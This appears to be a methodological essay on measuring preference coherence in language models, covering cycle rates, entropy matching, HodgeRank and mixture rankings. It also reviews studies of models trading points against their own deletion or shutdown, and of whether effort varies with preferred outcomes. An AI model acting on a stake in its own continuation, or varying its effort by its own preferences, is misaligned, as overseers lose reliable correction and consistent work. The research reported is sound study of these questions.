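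Position bias alone can make a model appear to have a coherent ranking. Suppose a test always lists a before b, b before c and a before c. A model that always picks the first option will appear to rank a above b and b above c, with complete certainty and no cycles. If the researcher swaps the options in every pair, the apparent ranking reverses. A test that uses a single presentation order can therefore give a perfect coherence score to a deterministic model that ignores the content of the options.

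When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the results looked more orderly. Of the individual sets, 60% had passed the lenient test and 22% had fitted a mixture of rankings, while four of the five averages passed both tests. All four ranked physical care as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the model's individual sets. The researchers call this transitive structure illusory.

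That seems right for the mixture test, which averaging makes easier to pass, but it is less convincing for the lenient test. Arbitrary majorities among seven options follow a single ranking only about once in 400 times, so chance is a poor explanation for four successes out of five, let alone for four similar rankings. The averages probably reflect something the models share. One possibility is the severity of the examples, since human raters judged the physical-care violations to be worse than the disloyal acts at every level. A model could have such a stable average tendency without ranking the seven violations consistently in any one set.

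The averages also go beyond removing the nuisance of presentation order, because they combine severity levels and so mix questions about different acts. Averaging only the two orders at each severity level would be more informative and would leave 30 sets. This can be done with the existing data, since the researchers published the probabilities for all 60.

Averaging over different versions of a question also means that temperature can change which option appears to be the favourite. Suppose a model picks x over y 79% of the time in one version and 38% of the time in each of two others. The average is 52%, so x appears to be the favourite. At a third of the temperature, the shares become 98%, 19% and 19%, and the average drops to 45%. Now y appears to be the favourite, although the model still picks the same option more often in each version.

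### Comparing two models at equal entropy

For models that answer with one letter and provide log-probabilities, a researcher can compare coherence at the same level of randomness:

1. Give both models the same pairs of options and the same wording. Record the log-odds of the two answers in both presentation orders, at a temperature of 1 and without truncated sampling.
2. For each pair, average the two log-odds to get the preference gap, g. Report the position term separately.
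3. Choose a target for the average entropy of the choices. For each model, find the temperature τ at which the choice probabilities 1/(1 + e^(−g/τ)) have that average entropy.
4. Recompute the cycle rate, accuracy and other scores from these new probabilities. If a score depends on the number of answers, simulate the same number for both models.
5. Repeat the comparison at several entropy targets, and resample the options to see how uncertain the differences are.

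The third step has a unique solution unless the model is exactly indifferent on every pair. At temperature zero, the average entropy in bits equals the share of pairs that are exact ties. It rises steadily with temperature towards one bit, so a simple numerical search will find the right temperature for any target in between. The fourth step uses calculated probabilities because sampling the model again at the new temperature would bring the position term back.

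Matching can reverse a comparison between two models. In a hypothetical example, one model has preference gaps of 4 between a and b, 4 between b and c, and 2 between a and c. For the same pairs, the other has gaps of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, which fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly.

| | Sharper model | Looser model |
|---|---|---|
| Choice probabilities (ab, bc, ac) | 98%, 98%, 88% | 60%, 60%, 69% |
| Average entropy | 0.26 bits | 0.95 bits |
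| Cycle rate as measured | 11.5% | 22.2% |
| Cycle rate with both at 0.26 bits | 11.5% | 1.0% |
| Cycle rate with both at 0.95 bits | 24.9% | 22.2% |

As measured, the sharper model has about half as many cycles as the looser one. Setting the looser model's temperature to about 0.16 matches its entropy to the sharper model's, and it then has far fewer cycles than the sharper model. When both are matched at 0.95 bits, the looser model still has fewer cycles, but the difference is much smaller because nearly random choices produce cycles close to 25% of the time whatever the underlying preferences. Entropy targets near one bit therefore distinguish models poorly.

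Without log-probabilities, the researcher has to estimate the gaps from repeated answers. If the answers for a pair are unanimous, the size of its gap is unknown, so the researcher cannot calculate how they would split at a higher temperature. The researcher can instead sharpen the looser model's estimated probabilities, but this magnifies sampling error. If an indifferent model chooses x in 11 of 20 answers, multiplying the estimated gap by 5.4 turns an apparent 55% preference into 75%. Collecting more answers reduces the problem, as does applying the same procedure to data simulated from a perfect ranking with the same number of answers.

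### What equal entropy does not fix

Two models with the same average entropy can have different cycle rates, because the entropy can be spread differently over the pairs. If a model splits 89-11 on every pair, its average entropy is 0.5 bits, and its cycle rate is about 10% if its majority choices follow a ranking. Another model might divide a long list of options into two equal groups, always prefer the first group to the second, and be indifferent within each. Its average entropy is also about 0.5 bits, but its cycle rate is about 6%. Neither model has a majority cycle, so the difference in cycle rate doesn't show which model's preferences are more orderly. The benchmark for each model must also reproduce that model's pattern of strong and weak preferences.

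Removing the position term can also hide real inconsistency. If a model chooses by position in actual use, its decisions are inconsistent, however orderly the preference gaps are. The gaps may also depend on the wording of the question. Sharpening makes a small effect of wording look like a firm preference, so the procedure needs several wordings to distinguish the two.

For reasoning models, there may be no temperature setting that produces the matched probabilities, because changing the temperature can also change the reasoning. A researcher can still rescale the shares of complete responses that choose each option and compare the results, but the rescaled shares don't predict how either model would behave at another temperature.

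## Measures of coherence that do not reward determinism

Some coherence scores stay the same when all of a model's preferences become sharper or flatter by the same factor, so they can be used to compare two models without matching their entropy. For other scores, a suitable baseline removes at least part of the effect of sharpness. In the formulas below, g(x,y) is a model's log-odds gap between x and y, averaged over both presentation orders, and is positive when the model favours x.

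### Cycles among majority choices

The simplest of these scores is the share of triples that are majority cycles, meaning that g(a,b), g(b,c) and g(c,a) all have the same sign. As shown earlier, sharpening can't change this score. *Who can we trust?* (2026), a paper on language models as judges of text, turns each choice probability into a yes-or-no preference and then computes its cycle rate this way.

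If researchers compare every pair, they don't need to look for cycles of more than three options, because three of the options in any longer cycle also form a cycle. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle. If a beats c, then a, c and d form one.

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith found a way to count cycles without checking each triple. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others. If option i beats s(i) options in total, it is the winner in s(i)(s(i)−1)/2 triples. The number of cycles among n options is therefore

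T = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ s(i)(s(i)−1)/2.

Their coefficient of consistency, ζ, is 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of cyclic triples and T_max is the largest number possible with n items. T_max is n(n²−1)/24 for odd n and n(n²−4)/24 for even n. For long lists, ζ is close to one minus four times the share of triples that are cyclic, so choices made by coin flip score about zero.

The coefficient ignores sharpness only if it is calculated from majority choices. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) calculate it from single answers, so it rises as choices become more deterministic. Their simulations give 30 options equally spaced utilities under a Bradley-Terry model. With a log-odds gap of 0.3 between neighbours, ζ is about 0.86. Doubling every gap would raise it to about 0.97, although the ranking is perfect in both cases.

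Pokharel and colleagues also measure whether two separate runs produce the same ranking. They had three small models decide which homeless households or emergency patients should have priority. On all four datasets, Llama 3 8B had the highest ζ and Qwen2.5 7B had the highest agreement between runs. In their simulations, both measures rise as choices sharpen, so a difference in sharpness alone is unlikely to explain why different models scored highest on the two measures. Agreement between runs cannot replace a coherence score, because a deterministic model with arbitrary answers would produce the same ranking every time it answered the full set of questions.

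*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) uses a different measure, the minimum feedback arc set, which counts the comparisons that contradict the best-fitting ranking. In the earlier example with the integers from 0 to 101, one reversed pair could produce either one cycle or 100, but this count is one in both cases. Finding the minimum is computationally hard for long lists. Computing the count from single answers also has two effects. The count falls as choices become more deterministic, and it is affected by a preference for one position. The paper asked about every pair once in each presentation order, so a model that always picked the first option would contradict any ranking in exactly half of its answers. Researchers can avoid both effects by using the signs of g instead of single answers.

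All of these counts require reliable majorities. If a model picks x 60% of the time, about 65 answers are needed for a 95% chance that the observed majority is correct. At 55%, about 270 are needed. Log-probabilities remove this difficulty for models that answer with one letter, but majority counts still ignore the strength of preferences. This matters because a few cycles among options that a model values almost equally are much less serious than the same number among options it clearly distinguishes.

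### Strong transitivity as a yes-or-no test

Strong stochastic transitivity also depends on the sizes of the gaps. The score is the share of triples in which g(a,b) and g(b,c) are both at least zero but g(a,c) is smaller than the larger of the two. Like the share of majority cycles, this share stays the same when every gap grows by the same factor.

The test needs far more data than a count of majority cycles, especially for models whose choices are nearly deterministic. A researcher needs about 800 answers per pair to have a 95% chance of telling which of two pairs has the higher choice probability when the true values are 98% and 99%. With only 20 answers per pair, the answers will often be unanimous for both pairs.

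### The cyclic share of the log-odds gaps

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, proposed a method, now called HodgeRank, that splits a set of pairwise preferences into a part that fits a ranking and a part that runs in circles. The input can be log-odds gaps. The method finds the utilities s whose differences come closest to the gaps, in the sense of least squares, and treats whatever remains as cyclic. If every pair has been compared and all count equally, s(x) is simply the average of g(x,y) over all n options, counting g(x,x) as zero. Then

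cyclic share = Σ (g(x,y) − s(x) + s(y))² / Σ g(x,y)²,

where both sums run over all pairs.

Suppose the gaps around a triple are 2 for a over b, 1 for b over c, and −2 for c over a. They sum to 1, whereas the gaps in a Bradley-Terry model would sum to zero. The fitted utilities are 4/3, −1/3 and −1, which give gaps of 5/3, 2/3 and −7/3 and leave a remainder of 1/3 on each edge. The squared original gaps sum to 9 and the squared remainders to 1/3, so the cyclic share is 3.7%. If every gap were ten times as wide, each remainder would be 10/3 and the share would still be 3.7%.

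Jiang, Lim and colleagues point out a close parallel with currency markets. If the logarithms of three exchange rates around a loop add up to zero, a trader who goes around the loop ends with the amount they started with. If the total is anything else, a trader can profit by going around the loop in one direction.

The cyclic share can be above zero even when a model's preferences don't form a cycle. The triple just described has the transitive ranking abc. Both models in the opening example have a cyclic share of 11% because their three gaps are equal, whereas under Bradley-Terry utilities the gap between the top and bottom options would be the sum of the other two. The measure therefore tests whether the gaps fit Bradley-Terry utilities, which is a stricter requirement than the decision-theoretic standard of coherence.

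Using the cyclic share also means assuming that sharpening multiplies the log-odds, as a change of temperature does. Suppose a model follows a Thurstonian rule in which options a, b and c have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and the same normal noise. If it picks a over b 84% of the time, its cyclic share is 0.3%. Cutting the noise to a third raises the share to 3.6%, even though the utilities stay the same. The share would be zero in both cases if the probabilities were converted with the inverse normal distribution function instead of to log-odds.

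Sampling error is a bigger problem in practice. With 20 answers to a 60-40 choice, the estimated gap has a variance of about 0.21, more than the square of the true gap (0.16). In a long list, nearly all of this error counts as cyclic, since random gaps among n options have an average cyclic share of 1 − 2/n. A model whose choices are mostly around 60-40 could therefore have a measured share above one half even if its utilities are perfectly ordered. At 90-10, the error would contribute only about a tenth. Estimating the gaps from a few answers thus brings back the confound that the measure is supposed to avoid, so researchers need log-probabilities or large samples.

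The remainder can have two components. One comes from inconsistent triples. The other comes from longer loops in which every complete triple is consistent, and it is always zero when no pairs are missing. Jiang, Lim and colleagues interpret the first as a sign that the order of closely ranked options is unreliable, though the broad order may still hold. They interpret the second as a more global problem. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses a related decomposition to train language models on human preferences, with a Bradley-Terry model for the transitive part and a separate model for the cyclic part.

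### Log loss minus entropy

The log loss of fitted utilities can't be lower than the average entropy of the choices. Subtracting that entropy leaves the loss that comes from the utilities alone:

excess loss = log loss − average entropy.

One measure of coherence is the average KL divergence from the fitted probabilities to the true ones, which is zero if the utilities reproduce every choice probability exactly. A nearly random model with well-ordered utilities can therefore score as well as a nearly deterministic one.

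When the fit is imperfect, the excess loss still depends on sharpness. If the three choices in the opening example all have a probability of 60%, the best Bradley-Terry fit has an excess loss of 0.002 nats. At 90% it is 0.024, and at 99% it is back down to 0.009. One alternative is to divide the improvement over coin flips by the largest improvement possible:

(ln 2 − log loss) / (ln 2 − average entropy).

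The score obtained by division is 1 for a perfect Bradley-Terry model at any sharpness, and 0 for three equally strong choices in a cycle. But in the opening example it rises from 0.89 at 60% to 0.93 at 90% and 0.99 at 99%, so the 99% model looks better than the 60% model, whereas it looks worse when subtraction is used.

Both versions should use pairs held out from the fit, and both need accurate entropies. For a nearly random choice, an entropy estimate from twenty answers is too low by about 0.025 nats on average. That bias is more than ten times the excess loss of the 60% model, so the correction would be mostly error.

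### Baselines for the cycle rate

In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the power of a consistency test by simulating consumers who choose at random from the same budgets as the real ones. The test's power is the share of simulated consumers who fail it. For language models, a simulated chooser that picks at random once for each pair of options, then always repeats that choice, would fail a test of transitivity 25% of the time with three options, 88% with five and 99.8% with seven.

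This baseline shows whether a test is demanding, but it doesn't correct for sharpness. For that, the observed cycle rate also has to be compared with the rate of a perfectly ranked model that is equally sharp. The two baselines can be combined into one score, which is a construction for illustration and not an established measure:

normalized cycle score = (25% − observed rate) / (25% − lowest rate possible at that sharpness).

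A score of 0 means the choices contain as many cycles as coin flips would, and 1 means they contain no more than noise around a ranking would produce. If all choices are equally sharp, the score is 1 − 4c, where c is the share of triples with a majority cycle, so it does not depend on how sharp the choices are. The two models compared earlier, with cycle rates of 24% and 10.6%, have normalized scores of 1 and 0.6, which correctly puts the model without majority cycles first.

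The score becomes unstable close to indifference. At 60%, the denominator is one percentage point, while the standard error of a cycle rate from 1,000 independent triples is about 1.4 points, so the 95% interval for a perfectly ranked model's score would run from about −1.6 to 3.6. Reducing the standard error of the score to 0.1 would take more than 180,000 triples at 60%, but 1,000 are enough at 90%.

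The score also depends on sharpness when the gaps differ in size. The lowest possible rate for a triple then occurs when the widest gap is between the top and bottom options. If the gaps are 4, 4 and 2, with the narrowest between top and bottom, the observed rate is 11.5% and the lowest possible is 1.8%, for a score of 0.58. Dividing all three gaps by ten lowers the score to 0.01, so for real models the score can supplement a comparison at equal entropy but can't replace it.

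The table applies these measures to four hypothetical models, each with three equally strong choices. Two of the models have a ranking, and the other two have a majority cycle.

| Measure | Ranking, 60% | Ranking, 99% | Cycle, 60% | Cycle, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled cycle rate | 24% | 1% | 28% | 97% |
| Majority cycle | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strong transitivity | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
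| Cyclic share | 11% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Log loss minus entropy (nats) | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.637 |
| Share of possible improvement | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalized cycle score | 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 |

### Testing for a single noisy ranking

Chawla and colleagues used strong transitivity to test whether noise around one ranking can explain the inconsistencies of real models. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model saw all 1,225 pairs in each task, under four wordings and in both presentation orders.

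They first rank the items by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an item wins. Their test statistic, the deficit, is the shortfall from strong transitivity described earlier, averaged over triples taken in this order. Sampling error produces some deficit even in a model that satisfies strong transitivity, so they simulate how much to expect. They fit a curve that predicts each choice probability from the difference between the two items' Borda counts, requiring only that the curve never falls and passes through 50% at zero. They then draw 1,000 artificial datasets from the curve, with as many answers per pair as the real data. Because the curve is fitted to the model's own choices, this benchmark reflects how close to deterministic those choices are.

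The observed deficit was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every pair of model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Differences in wording and presentation order do not explain the result. The researchers repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order for 27 of the 28 pairs of model and task, and every test was significant at the 5% level. The median excess deficit ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

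Chawla and colleagues conclude that no random utility model with a single ranking can account for this. Their conclusion holds for models with equal, independent noise, such as Bradley-Terry, but not for the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues, in which unequal noise can cause violations of strong transitivity. These violations can be large. If a, b and c have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and only c is noisy, with a standard deviation of 10, the model picks a over b almost always, b over c 54% of the time and a over c 58% of the time, which is a deficit of 0.42. A test of moderate transitivity would also apply to the Thurstonian model.

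The simulated benchmark also becomes less accurate for sharp models. Its fitted curve gives the same choice probability to all pairs with the same difference in Borda counts, which is roughly right if the utilities lie close together relative to the noise. Suppose a Bradley-Terry model gives two options utilities of 10 and 5 and the other 48 utilities near zero. The top two both beat nearly every other option, so their Borda counts differ by only 0.027, although the model picks the better one 99% of the time. If two of the other options had the same difference, the model would pick the better one only about 53% of the time. Simulated answers from sharp Bradley-Terry models would show whether this error leads to false rejections.

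### Several rankings or one noisy option

Chawla and colleagues prefer to explain the violations by a mixture of rankings. In their mixture model, each answer comes from one of up to five components, chosen at random according to fixed weights. A component has its own utilities, θ, and a probability α of simply tossing a coin, so its choice probability is

α/2 + (1−α) / (1 + e^(−(θ(x) − θ(y)))).

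The effective number of components in the mixture is e raised to the entropy of the weights. It is 1 if one component has all the weight and 5 if five have equal weight. It was 1.6 or more in 19 of the 28 combinations of model and task, though the estimates had not converged properly in four of them. The highest value was 4.89, for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas. The mixture also predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

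In the other nine combinations, one component was practically enough, yet most of these models still violated strong transitivity. On half-lives, Gemma 3 12B needed only one component but had a median excess deficit of 0.041, while GPT-OSS 20B needed two and had an excess of only 0.019. Something other than a mixture of rankings must therefore cause at least some of the violations, and unequal noise is an obvious candidate.

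The city comparisons suggest the same. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two components of the mixture, which had a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the main component. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% on average. A single ranking with an unusually noisy utility for Denver would also concentrate violations in those triples. Chawla and colleagues compared the mixture with Bradley-Terry models, with and without coin tosses, but not with a Thurstonian model that lets each city have its own variance.

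Denver's win rates can distinguish the two explanations. If Denver moves between two places in the ranking, it should beat every city between them about equally often. If its utility has normal noise, its share of wins should fall steadily as the other city gets larger. Sharpening would settle Denver's place in a single ranking if the cause is noise, but if the model has several rankings, sharpening could produce firm majority preferences that match none of them.

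### Measuring preferences when every answer is the same

When a model always picks the same option, its answers don't show how large the log-odds gap between the options is. Sampling at a higher temperature can reveal the size of the gap. With a gap of 8, for example, the model picks the favored option 99.97% of the time at a temperature of 1 but 83% of the time at a temperature of 5. Multiplying the gap estimated at the higher temperature by 5 converts it back to the original scale, but it also multiplies the sampling error by 5. With 20 answers at a temperature of 5, the estimate of a gap of 8 has a standard error of about 3, and reducing that error to 1 takes nearly 200 answers.

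Pairs of options that the model values almost equally also help to estimate utilities, because the model gives mixed answers to them. They are not useful for counting cycles, because the cycle rate among them will be close to 25% whatever the ranking.

Graded trade-offs make use of deterministic answers instead of trying to avoid them. The researcher offers an option x against a sum of money and varies the sum until the choice switches. If the choice probability is

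p = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(V(x) − V(m)))),

it equals one half when V(m) = V(x), and κ has no effect on where that happens. A deterministic model needs very few answers, since each one halves the range in which the switch can lie. Ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range. Once the researcher has a switching point for each option, coherence can be tested by how often the direct choice between two options agrees with the order of their switching points.

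Position bias can move the switching point, so the researcher needs to find it in both presentation orders. The researcher also needs more answers from a less deterministic model to reach the same precision, and sampling error will make some of that model's direct choices disagree with its switching points. The method gives no estimate for a model that never switches within the range offered.

### How a trade-off study treats constant answers

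Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, used graded trade-offs to test whether eight models have preferences about their own treatment. The model plays a game in which it picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, with the stated goal of maximizing points. In five of the six scenarios, picking 3 also has a bad consequence for the model, such as deletion, shutdown or less computing capacity. In the sixth, picking 2 earns it free time. The severity of the consequence, or the amount of free time, ranges from 0 to 10, and each model answered 50 times at each level.

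Mikaelson and colleagues used logistic regression to test whether the share of answers choosing 3 changed with the level. It did in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario. They sorted the combinations into four tiers. The top tier, "adaptive", requires a large, statistically significant effect and a gradual change. A sharp switch can reach only the second tier, "threshold". One combination was adaptive, four were threshold, 17 were weak and 26 showed no trade-off. They count only the adaptive and threshold combinations as meaningful preference coherence and conclude that current models lack unified preference structures.

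Constant choices are a problem for this conclusion. The regression excluded combinations in which the answers didn't vary, and the classification put them in the bottom tier. In 14 of the 26 combinations without a trade-off, the model chose its main option equally often at every level. These include all six scenarios for Gemini 1.5 Pro and four for Claude Opus 4.1. A model that always picks 3 is doing what the prompt asks, and its choices fit both a coherent preference for points over everything else on offer and complete indifference to the consequences. The experiment can't show a trade-off in these cases, but that is not evidence of incoherence.

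Determinism lowers the result here, unlike with most of the usual scores. The only adaptive combination was Gemini 2.5 Pro when the consequence was a restriction of its capabilities. Its fitted curve has a slope of −0.72 and crosses 50% at a level of 5.15. Halving the temperature would double the slope, and the largest change between neighbouring levels would then be 33 percentage points. That change would count as a switch rather than as gradual, so the model would move to the second tier even though its switching point stayed the same.

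Sampling noise can also lower a model's classification, because a change counts as gradual only if it never reverses direction from one level to the next. With 50 answers per level, a model that followed Gemini's fitted curve exactly would show at least one reversal more than half the time. GPT-4o's slope in the same scenario was almost identical, at −0.73, but the researchers classed its transition as unstable and its trade-off as weak. It would be fairer to compare the models by their switching points and margins of error than by their tiers.

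### Whether preferences carry over to other behaviour

A model could answer two-option questions consistently without showing the same preferences in anything else it does. Tests in a different format can check for this, and determinism alone doesn't help a model pass them. If its answers were fixed but arbitrary, we would have no reason to expect its two-option choices to predict how it divides up money or how well it writes.

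Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five unnamed frontier models on 72 possible recipients of donations. They ranked the recipients by each model's pairwise choices and also asked the model to rank 36 of them directly. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.91 or 0.92 for every model. Each recipient appeared in 71 pairs, and the researchers repeated each pair five times, so noise in single answers largely averaged out of the pairwise ranking.

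The models' preferences also predicted their advice. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to support, the recommendations had a rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 with the model's preferences. This question is almost the same as the preference question, so the agreement isn't surprising. In a better test, the models had to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, and the correlations were still 0.80 to 0.91. All five models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

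Effects on the quality of work were much weaker. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed some sign of the opposite, and two showed no relationship. In the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required tools, they found no significant effect, but the samples were too small to detect a modest one.

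*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested the link to effort more directly, using the utility fits described earlier. All 28 fits exceeded 0.85 accuracy on held-out pairs. The models chose at temperature 0, so sampling noise had little effect on the labels, and the high accuracy is better evidence of a ranking than it would be at temperature 1. For outcomes that involved saving people or animals, the fitted utilities also rose almost perfectly with the number saved.

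Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won, and they drew that outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other models judged pairs of texts without seeing this promise. Texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit, and larger differences in utility did not produce larger differences in quality.

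The judges could detect changes in effort. When the prompt urged the model to do its best, the texts won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable benefit in 25 of the 28 combinations. Texts written for an openly harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts from a competition that promised no outcome. The models therefore responded to some outcomes, but not in proportion to their measured preferences. Zhou and Ackerman suggest that the methods do not find desires of the kind that motivate animals.

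This counts against treating a fitted utility function as a general account of a model's behavior, but not against the coherence of its choices. A person can rank charities consistently and still work equally hard for each of them. As one explanation for the small effects they found, Slama and colleagues suggest that post-training might teach a model to do every task well regardless of who benefits.

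Comparisons between models in this kind of test still need a correction for noise, because random answers weaken any correlation. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between repeated measurements in each format. If a model's choices and its donations correlate at 0.72, and each measurement correlates with its own repetition at 0.8, the corrected value is 0.9. A more deterministic model might have an observed correlation of 0.88 and repeat correlations of 0.98, which also gives a corrected value of about 0.9. The correction is unreliable when the repeat correlations are low, and it can't remove a bias that affects both formats, such as a tendency to favour familiar names.
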